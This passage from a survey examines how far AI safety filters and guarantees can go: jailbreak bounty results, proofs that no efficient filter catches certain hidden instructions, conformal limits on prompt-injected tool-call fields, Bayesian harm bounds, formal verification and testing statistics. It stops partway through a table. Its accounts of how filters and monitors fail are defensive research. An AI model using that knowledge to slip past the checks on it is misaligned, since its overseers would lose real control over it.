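The two-stage system in the table shows how much the statements can differ. In the reward programme, testers sent 569,000 queries and found no method that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The negative result was accurate for the programme's testers but misleading about whether such jailbreaks existed.

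Some hours of testing therefore reveal more than others. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with government testing bodies in the United States and Britain. Access to the classifiers' scores helped the testers refine their attacks, and long collaboration uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. An hour of testing with the scores probably reveals more than an hour without them.

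Anthropic says its testers had "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" for the final system, and acknowledges in the same post that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Both statements are accurate, but a headline that dropped "yet discovered" would make the much stronger claim that no universal jailbreak exists.

A model can have no known universal jailbreak and still have jailbreaks that matter. In June 2026, Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. Yet a jailbreak that the company described as narrow had triggered a response from the US government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) later reported that a new classifier blocked the technique behind US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure is an average over uses of one known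 technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

### When a perfect filter cannot exist

Better engineering could lower all of these error rates. Amer and colleagues determine whether it could bring them to zero for an idealised language model. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a guard can avoid misses by blocking everything or avoid false positives by passing everything.

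Their main theorem assumes that the model can output any finite text. Under that assumption, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given text is forbidden.

If an algorithm decides the policy, an exact guard can run it. Conversely, an exact guard would provide such an algorithm. To decide whether a text is forbidden, the algorithm searches through prompts and the model's random choices until it finds a combination that produces the text. The search must end because every text is a possible output. The algorithm then gives the prompt and text to the guard and returns its verdict.

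If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A guard that made only finitely many mistakes could be corrected with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

A policy against a list of banned phrases is decidable, because a program can scan the text for them, but a policy against all programs that ever perform a harmful action is undecidable. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it without side effects and then, if it finishes, deletes a file. Deciding whether this program ever deletes the file means deciding whether the computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every computation.

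The theorem has large exceptions, which Amer and colleagues set out themselves.

- If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so an exact guard exists in principle. Deployed language models usually have such a limit. For an undecidable policy, however, no general procedure can construct the right guard from the length limit.
- If a program can run for only a known number of steps, a guard can run it and see what it does.
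- If the violation is a specific action, such as a payment, a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one can be exact. This fails when the harm lies in the content of a message, because the monitor then has to judge the text before delivery.

The theorem also sets no lower limit on the average error. For any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. It passes a long enough finite list of permitted texts and blocks everything else, so infinitely many mistakes can have a tiny total probability. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering, but it cannot explain why a particular filter misses 4% of a test set.

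### When a perfect filter is too slow

Even where an exact guard exists, it may take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, under assumptions from cryptography, that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can uncover and follow an instruction hidden this way, but a filter that runs for less time cannot detect it. The filter could avoid this problem by running as long as the model does, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model at all, and who would ensure the filter itself was safe.

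Checking answers does not always help. A second theorem shows that for any model, one can define another model and a standard of harm so that the new model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the original model's answers. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

These are existence results. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main theorem may behave in contrived ways, and the theorem does not show that Claude or any other current model resembles it. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. That is a good reason for caution, but the existence of some models that defeat external filters does not establish their broader conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe.

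Current filters usually satisfy one assumption of the main theorem, that a filter uses far less compute than the model it protects. But the 2026 system also uses the protected model's internal activations, and self-assessment uses the protected model itself. Such filters can draw on computation the model has already done, so the result for fast external filters does not directly apply to them. But if the model is untrustworthy, its assessment of its own conversations may be untrustworthy too.

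### Stating the errors one will accept

Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate, for a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce an output defined by its meaning or effect. They say the policy should also specify which errors are acceptable and who reviews the cases that the guard gets wrong. Where exactness matters, they favour controlling an agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them.

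They want the harm from blocking counted too, because a filter can obey its policy perfectly and still cause harm by withholding a warning or a remedy. The theorem shows that errors are unavoidable for some policies, but people still have to decide which errors to accept. The advice is sound even for decidable policies, since an attacker can exploit an imperfect filter whether or not a perfect one exists.

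Anthropic published an expectation close to this form in 2025. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly known and working on no more than one day in every five to ten. The stated adversary needs help over weeks or months and relies on methods that can be found by searching the internet. The rate is an average over time, so on a day when such a jailbreak worked, the filter might stop nobody who used it.

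In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it knew of no such public method since May 2025. Its reward programme and outside testers had found jailbreaks privately, and these took longer to fix than the company had hoped. The one-in-five-to-ten figure does not cover an attacker who finds a method and keeps it secret. Anthropic treats that as a separate threat, less likely but plausible.

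## Can a guarantee be given for each individual output?

A user learns little about a single answer from a model's average failure rate. Some methods have proofs that come closer to a guarantee for each output. Conformal methods use past examples to set a threshold that limits the average error on the next case, either overall or within a group. A method by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues estimates the risk of each action separately, and formal verification can cover every input in a stated set, but both need stronger assumptions about how the world works.

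### From calibration data to a threshold

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a proven limit on expected loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended an older technique, conformal prediction, to cover many kinds of loss. For example, a developer could use it to set a safety filter's threshold so that the filter misses at most 5% of harmful texts on average.

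1. The developer collects 999 harmful texts that played no part in training the filter. These are the calibration data.
2. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many of the texts the filter would miss. A lower threshold blocks more texts, so lowering it can never add misses.
3. The developer adds 1 to the count and divides by 1,000, which is one more than the number of texts.
4. The developer picks the highest threshold at which the result is at most 5%. The filter may therefore miss at most 49 of the 999 texts.

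In general, with n calibration cases, losses L₁ to Lₙ, a largest possible loss B and a target α, the rule is

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the theorem is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

The extra case in the formula is the next text, which the filter has not yet processed. The proof assumes that the 1,000 texts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new text is then equally likely to hold any place among the 1,000. If the filter misses at most 50 of them, the chance that the new text is one of those misses is at most 5%. The developer doesn't know the new text's score, so the rule counts it as a miss in advance.

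With 10 calibration texts, the result can't go below 1/11, or about 9%, even if the filter catches all of them. A 5% target needs at least 19 texts.

The loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum. The error rate among answered questions, for example, breaks the condition. If a model answers ten questions and gets one wrong, its error rate is 10%. If a stricter threshold leaves only five answers, including the wrong one, the rate rises to 20%. Controlling this rate requires other statistical tests.

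The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the expected loss is an average over the calibration data as well as the next case. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their method to images of gut polyps, limiting the average share of polyp pixels missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though some of that spread comes from the finite number of test images. A hospital would calibrate only once and might get one of those splits. Even in a split that met the limit, the software could miss an entire polyp in one image if it missed few enough pixels in the others.

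Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied the method to medical summaries written by a language model. Their system flags sentences that the patient's records may not support, and the target was for at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that the system had not flagged. The rule allows 51 such summaries among 350 calibration documents. On summaries of hospital stays, the system flagged an average of 2.3 sentences per summary, and 12.5% of the test summaries contained an unsupported sentence that it had not flagged. This met the target, but a doctor reading one summary can't take 15% as the limit on the risk for that patient. Bedi and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to single documents or subgroups.

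### What an overall rate can hide

Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 summaries concern adults and 1,000 concern children. If none of the adults' summaries contains an unflagged error but half of the children's do, 500 summaries contain one, and the overall rate is 5%. A system can therefore meet a 5% guarantee while failing on half of the children's summaries. If only 5% of the summaries concerned children, all of those could contain unflagged errors and the system could still meet the guarantee.

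The alternative to a marginal guarantee like this one is a conditional guarantee, which holds for each input. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with the example of a doctor who gives a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and says the range has a 95% chance of containing the true result. Under a marginal guarantee, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Under a conditional guarantee, each patient's range has a 95% chance of being right given that patient's age, family history and symptoms.

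### Why no useful method covers every input

Conformal methods are distribution-free, meaning they assume nothing about the shape of the data. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can both be distribution-free and give a conditional guarantee. A method that did both would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly. The doctor would have to say that blood pressure could change by any amount.

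The reason is that the data contain no other patient exactly like the new one. Results could follow a regular pattern for everyone else but not for this patient, and the calibration data would look the same either way. A method that must be right under every possible distribution has to allow for that possibility.

The theorem does not strictly apply to prompts, because they are finite texts and each has some probability of recurring. But a long prompt will almost never appear in the calibration data, so a developer who assumes nothing about how similar prompts relate has no evidence about that prompt. A filter would then have to block nearly everything to guarantee safety on each prompt.

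Barber and colleagues also tried requiring the guarantee to hold only for every group above a certain size, which is a weaker requirement. Tightening the overall guarantee is a simple way to meet it. If at most 0.5% of all ranges are wrong, then at most 5% can be wrong in any group that makes up a tenth of the patients. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better.

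Guarantees for small groups require a very low overall failure rate and a lot of calibration data. To keep failures below 1% in every group that makes up at least one in a thousand users, a developer would need an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Conformal risk control would need at least 99,999 calibration cases to reach that target, with no failures among them.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

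A more practical compromise is to name the groups beforehand and calibrate separately for each. In the summaries example, the developer would set one threshold using adults' records and another using children's, with a 5% limit for each group. The guarantee is still an average within each group, so the failure rate could still be high among newborns.

The chance that at least one bound is false can grow with the number of groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the permitted chance of a false bound equally among the groups. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups, such as hard questions on one topic, below. The model answers a question if its confidence meets the threshold for the narrowest group that has a valid one. Otherwise, the system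 tries the broader groups.

Salem and colleagues set a limit of 10% on errors among the questions answered. When the mix of groups changed moderately between calibration and testing, a single overall threshold let errors exceed the limit in up to 47% of trials. On a set of school science questions, their method stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of the three models, though they note that this result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 0.6%. But the method reduced the share of questions the models answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set of questions, some models stopped answering altogether.

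The exact proof covers a version of the method that splits the calibration data among the levels of the tree. The default version reuses the same data at each level so the model can answer more questions. Its proven bound has an extra error term, which averaged less than 1 percentage point but reached about 34 points in the worst case on the small science set.

Developers can also let the threshold vary with features of the input. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports better reliability in subgroups with this approach than with one global threshold. But stronger guarantees for groups usually make a system more cautious, as *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) notes.

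### Separate limits for each part of a tool call

The groups don't have to be made up of people. When a language model acts as an agent, it sends structured commands called tool calls. A payment call, for example, has fields for the account and the amount. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent change the account, which would do far more damage than changing the wording of the payment note.

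*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold and limit for each type of field, or "role". Roles include targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's wishes and the system lets the change through.

If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that role. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so an overall limit of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of them. On one benchmark, a system with an overall limit of 10% had violations in 2.9% of fields, yet it let through every attack on a target field.

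Setting a separate limit for each role requires enough examples of that role. With n calibration fields, the lowest limit the method can certify is 1/(n + 1), even if none of the fields contains a violation. A limit of 1% therefore requires at least 99 fields. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields for each model, which was enough. But they had at most 22 credential fields for any model in any split of the data, so the lowest limit they could certify for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

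They therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands and certified a 1% limit for the combined group. This brings back a smaller version of the original problem, because if credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit on the pool would allow violations in 20% of credential fields. Rahman and colleagues observed no credential violations, but they report this as a measurement, not a guarantee.

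They tested the method on recorded runs of six models under attack. With a limit of 2%, violations occurred in at most 0.3% of target fields. In their main comparison, the attack success rate fell from 39.7% to zero. The task completion rate also fell, from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls and to 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. These figures are estimates, because the researchers did not rerun the agents after each intervention.

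The violation rate also depends on how common attacks are, because harmless fields count in the total. In these benchmarks, attackers altered about 85% to 94% of the target fields. In ordinary use the share might be 1%, in which case a system could meet a 1% limit while letting every attack through. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which gives a limit on the share of attacks that succeed. That limit still applies only to fields, so it does not cover an agent that picks the wrong tool or leaves out a necessary action.

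### When the model makes too many mistakes

A conformal method can withhold answers, but it can't make them better. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how many answers a system must withhold. If a share μ of a model's answers is wrong and the target is a lower share α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its answers. Suppose 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the target is 10%. Even a perfect detector would have to withhold 156 wrong answers, leaving 84 errors among the remaining 844. A real detector would also withhold some correct answers and would need to withhold more in total.

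The table gives Kotte's figures for some of the tasks, averaged over five models.

| Task | Wrong without withholding | Least share to withhold for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Humanities exam questions (MMLU) | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Extracting data into a fixed format (JSON) | 3.3% | None |

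Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and targets from 5% to 20%. Depending on the statistical bound, 51 to 80 combinations (7% to 11%) passed and received a certificate. Over five repetitions with different splits of the data, the bound that certified the most combinations produced 409 certificates, and only one of those systems exceeded its target on the test data.

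The low pass rate mostly reflects the models' error rates. The data-extraction task, which had few errors to begin with, passed easily, and larger models generally made fewer errors. Developers can use the formula as a quick check before calibration. If a model is wrong 80% of the time, no method that only withholds answers can give useful coverage at a 10% target. A certificate in this study limits, with 90% confidence, the average error among the answers the system gives, but it doesn't certify any particular answer.

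### Certifying text as a model writes it

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a conformal certificate with a filter that works during generation. A guardrail model checks the text after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guardrail rates the claim as too risky, the program deletes it and the language model generates a replacement. If the new attempts keep failing, the program randomly changes the language model's internal state to produce different text.

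The researchers then run the system on calibration prompts and calculate an upper bound on its risk. The risk of an answer is 1 minus the guardrail's estimated probability that the answer is safe. They tested two Llama models on harmful requests, including some with added text designed to defeat the models' safety training. With a limit of 0.10, the average measured risk stayed below it in every configuration they tested. The method took about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 with stored intermediate results, compared with over 40 seconds for generating ten answers and choosing the safest.

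The paper's main theorem states that the risk of an individual output is at most a calculated bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof, however, uses inequalities that bound the average risk, so it shows only that the average is within the bound with that probability. Suppose 5% of outputs have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. With 10,000 calibration outputs and δ = 0.01, the calculated bound would be about 0.06. The average risk of 0.05 is below that bound, but 5% of outputs exceed it, and the theorem as worded allows at most 1%.

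Another theorem in the paper comes closer to covering each output. An idealised version of the program keeps deleting and rewriting claims until the guardrail approves the text. If no later text can repair a bad claim, every finished answer passes the guardrail. As with the cost models used in training, an approved answer can still be harmful, and the same guardrail both steers the writing and scores the result. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

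### When deployment differs from calibration

All of these conformal guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration data. In the example with children's and adults' summaries, the overall failure rate is 5% when children are 10% of the patients. If a children's hospital adopts the system and children become 30% of the patients, the same software has an overall failure rate of 15%.

Separate limits for each group protect against this kind of change. If the failure rate is at most 5% among children and at most 5% among adults, it is at most 5% for any mix of the two. Separate limits don't help if the cases within a group change, for example because doctors start using a new style of notes.

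Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a change that the developer can measure. If children become three times as common, each child's record in the calibration data gets triple weight, and adults' records get less. For an unknown change, if a fixed threshold keeps expected loss below α on the old data and losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new data is at most α plus the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. With a 5% limit and a distance of 0.1, the failure rate could reach 15%. A developer rarely knows the distance, and an attacker who sends only unusual inputs can raise it close to 1.

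Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and ran them on another. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases, and the systems missed the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts its threshold as it runs also missed the target in 14. A more cautious monitor met it in all 16, but it needs feedback on whether each answer was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it releases, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee the target under arbitrary changes.

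The separate limits held in all eight conditions of the main tool-call test, with thresholds calibrated on other attacks or models. Rahman and colleagues call this an observation and reserve the word "certificate" for matching or freshly calibrated data. In another test, attackers no longer left the exact value they wanted in the text the agent read. A competing method with an old threshold then let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Fresh calibration reduced the rate for the separate limits to 0.04%, but the detector was so weak that the system also interfered with 84% of harmless fields.

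### Bounding the harm of a single action

A guarantee for each context is possible under stronger assumptions about the world. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues take this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. Their system considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory starts with a prior, a number for how plausible it is before any data arrive, which the system updates to a posterior as it makes observations. Before each action, the system calculates the probability of harm under each theory that is still plausible and uses the highest as its estimate.

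Suppose three theories remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2.3%. A system that rejects actions with a risk above 5% would allow the action on that basis. If theory C is true, however, the risk is 40%. The cautious method uses the highest probability of harm among the plausible theories, so it would reject the action as long as C counts as plausible.

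A number α between 0 and 1 determines which theories count. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. With α = 0.04, theory C stays, because its posterior of 5% is more than 0.04 × 100%. With α = 0.1, it drops out, and the estimated risk falls to 1%.

The theorem is that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every time and in every context. The proof relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, data produced by the true theory never push its posterior below δ times its prior. The posteriors of all theories add up to at most 1, so a theory at or above that level always passes the plausibility test.

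This is a per-instance guarantee, because it covers rare contexts as well as common ones. It doesn't require exchangeable data, so it holds even when the agent's actions change what it observes. But it bounds only a probability, so the risk of harm can build up over many actions.

The guarantee has several conditions.

- The true theory must be among those the system considers, with a prior above zero.
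- The theories must form a list, though the list can be infinite.
- Each theory must give a probability for harm, which either happens or doesn't.
- The system must calculate the posteriors exactly and find the most pessimistic plausible theory.

A small prior for the true theory makes the method very cautious. If that prior is one in a million and the desired confidence is 95%, α must be below 1 in 20 million, so the method can reject an action because of theories with almost no support.

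Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns about their rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the game ends in an explosion. There are 1,024 equally likely theories, so the theorem requires α below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence. With α close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when α was close to 1, and the system usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

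The draft *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can independently check the main assumption, which is that the system's theories include the true one. Checking it would require knowing that the system can model the world accurately wherever harm might occur, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish. The discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against text written with language models, so the draft has no authority of its own, but readers can easily check its argument against the theorem.

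The objection is right that the bound can fail if the true theory is missing, but assuming that the list contains the true theory is not equivalent to assuming the guarantee. Including the true theory somewhere in a long list is easier than knowing which theory is true. The list could contain every computer program that predicts observations, although nobody could run the calculation for such a list, and the tiny priors would make the system extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the closest available theories when the true one is missing. This protection is weaker because those theories can still underestimate harm.

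Bengio and colleagues list most of the practical difficulties themselves. They hope that theories covering only part of the world could remove the need for one complete and correct theory. They plan to use neural networks to approximate the posteriors, and ask how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the network underestimates. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post on his website, Bengio argues that more computing power would make these approximations more accurate, so safety could improve as AI systems grow. However, more computing power would not supply a missing theory.

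### Proofs that cover every case

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement, called a specification, for every input in a stated set. Suppose one unit in a neural network calculates max(0, 2a − b), where a and b can be any numbers from 0 to 1. Since 2a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, the output is always between 0 and 2. This argument covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing could do. A verifier can repeat the argument through a network, using each unit's output range as the input range for the next.

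The ranges can become too wide to be useful. If a later unit subtracts *a* from itself, the result is always 0, but a verifier that doesn't track that the two values are the same will calculate a range from −1 to 1. Such a verifier never misses a violation, but it may fail to certify a safe system. More precise methods take more computation.

A proof about a network's output does not show what happens when someone acts on that output. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore proposed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In it, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks the system against both. The cautious estimate of Bengio and colleagues is one way to build the verifier for individual actions.

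Suppose a company proves that its AI agent never sends a payment of more than €1,000 in any possible run, even if an attacker controls the agent's instructions. The agent could still send fifty payments of €900, because the specification limits only single payments. It could also send too much if the bank's software processes the amount in pounds but the amount is in euros in the world model used for the proof. In both cases the company loses money even though the proof is correct. Once a proof exists, it is still uncertain whether the specification captures what people want and whether the world model matches reality.

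Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this well. They say that the world model need only describe the effects that matter for the specification, and that it should overestimate the possible effects where it can. The car in the earlier example needed 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If its engineers know only that the brakes slow it by 4 to 6 metres per second every second, they can still prove that 50 metres is enough to stop. The assumptions are also written down, so other people can inspect and test them. Bengio and colleagues add that testing gives no guarantee when it finds nothing wrong, so a proof with stated assumptions can give stronger protection.

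The approach is most convincing when the specification is narrow and engineers understand the environment well. Some defences for AI agents already work this way, tracking where each piece of data came from and forbidding untrusted text from setting a recipient or an account. Rahman and colleagues say such systems give strong guarantees, but when they tested a simplified version of the strictest one, it interfered with 44.8% of harmless fields.

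A general requirement that an AI system cause no serious harm is much harder to verify. The world model would have to predict how people respond to advice, how markets react and what other AI systems do, and overestimating the possible effects might rule out every useful action. The specification would have to define harm precisely enough for a program to check. Bengio and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem, and they say it is an open question whether anyone can carry out the programme of Dalrymple and colleagues at all.

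## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Most AI systems are too complicated for proofs that cover every case, so developers test them. They run a system many times, count the violations and infer a failure rate. The best possible result is zero violations, and the number of tests determines how low a failure rate that result supports.

### Zero failures in n tests

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To get a limit at 95% confidence, find the rate at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5%:

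(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After 3 million tests without a failure, the limit is about 1 in a million.

Testing has to include many more runs than the future use it is meant to cover. To keep the chance of any failure in N future runs below 1%, a developer can aim for a failure rate below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 × N tests with no failures, or 300 million for a system that will run a million times.

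Passing any number of tests without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is zero. After 3 million passes, the true rate could still be 1 in 300 million, because a system with that rate has a 99% chance of passing all 3 million tests. A tester who declared the rate to be zero whenever a system passed them all would be wrong about such a system 99% of the time. That percentage approaches 100% as the true rate gets closer to zero, so the claim that the rate is zero has a confidence level of zero.

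The same tests support different limits at different confidence levels. The table gives them for 3,000 tests without a failure.

| Confidence level | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 4,300 |
| 95% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 650 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 430 |

A limit stated at 95% confidence can still be false. Suppose 20 systems each fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 runs, and each is tested 3,000 times. On average, one of them will pass every test, and its developer will report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

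A single failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer repairs the fault, the repaired system needs its own tests. The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of all failures at random, the limit when no failures are observed doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tests set no limit on that kind.

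### One try per question

Benchmarks often ask a model each question only once, so they don't distinguish questions it always gets wrong from those it sometimes gets wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that are easy for people, makes this distinction. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

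If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, its consistent score would also be 97%. If it had an independent 3% chance of failing on every try, it would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. The drop in the exam therefore means that many errors were on questions the models could answer on another try or in another wording. The consistent score is more relevant for someone who relies on a model for the same task every day.

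*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model passes a benchmark only if it scores 100%. The hardest benchmark it passes marks the limit of its reliability. Even a model with a perfect score on 300 questions could still have an error rate of 1 in 100, by the rule of three.

Repeated tries make an even larger difference in safety tests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Even if all 10,000 answers to a request were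 harmless, the chance of a harmful answer on each try could still be as high as 1 in 3,300.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Engineers met this limit long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft. Such software fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is about 1.1 million years for a single copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. By the rule of three, showing this level of reliability at 95% confidence would take 30 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

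Some researchers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models. Programmers find a fault, repair it and measure how often the new version fails, and the model extends the trend to later versions. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. The program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to appear.

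Butler and Finelli describe one exception. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take only 1.3 years. A language model can also answer test questions much faster than one user would ask them. But someone has to check the answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking often makes a test slower than real use.

Running two separately written programs together doesn't avoid the problem either. If each fails on 1 input in 100,000 and they fail independently, both fail on only 1 input in 10 billion. But confirming that independence would take about as much testing as the combined system would need, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments with such programs give no good reason to assume it.

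Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. They found that each kind supports only limited claims about dependability. Combining several kinds supports stronger claims, but these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of what an application requires.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that this limit applies to a failure rate together with a level of confidence in that rate. They also say that it varies with the system and the available evidence, and they reject other writers' view that it is a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. For example, cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the test setup is sound and whether the program that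 marks the results can be trusted.

### If the software might have no faults

Testing cannot distinguish a tiny failure rate from zero, but other evidence can make zero plausible. A short program that people have checked line by line may have no faults at all, in which case it will never fail, however long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build this possibility into the forecast. Let P be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failures in question, and let q be its failure probability per run if it does have one. The probability that it survives n runs is

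P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. The chance of surviving any number of runs is therefore at least P.

Suppose a program has passed 3,000 tests and will run a million times. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of a million runs without a failure is 3,001 in 1,003,001, or about 0.3%. Suppose instead that the assessor starts with a 90% belief that the program is fault-free and a 10% belief that it fails once in 100,000 runs. The tests raise the belief that it is fault-free only to 90.3%, because a faulty version would pass them all 97% of the time. The chance of a million runs without a failure is then also about 90.3%, because a faulty version would almost certainly fail at least once.

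Both forecasts use the same test results, so they differ only because of what the assessor believed beforehand. The forecast also depends on q. If a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 runs, it would probably have failed during the tests, and the forecast rises to 99.4%.

Assessors rarely know q, so Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the value that gives the worst forecast. A clean record shows that a fault is unlikely if q is large, and a fault hardly matters if q is tiny, so the worst value lies in between. It depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. The table, calculated from their formula, gives the lowest possible chance of no failure in future operation.

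| Initial belief that the software is fault-free | Future as long as the clean record | Ten times as long | 100 times as long | Any length |
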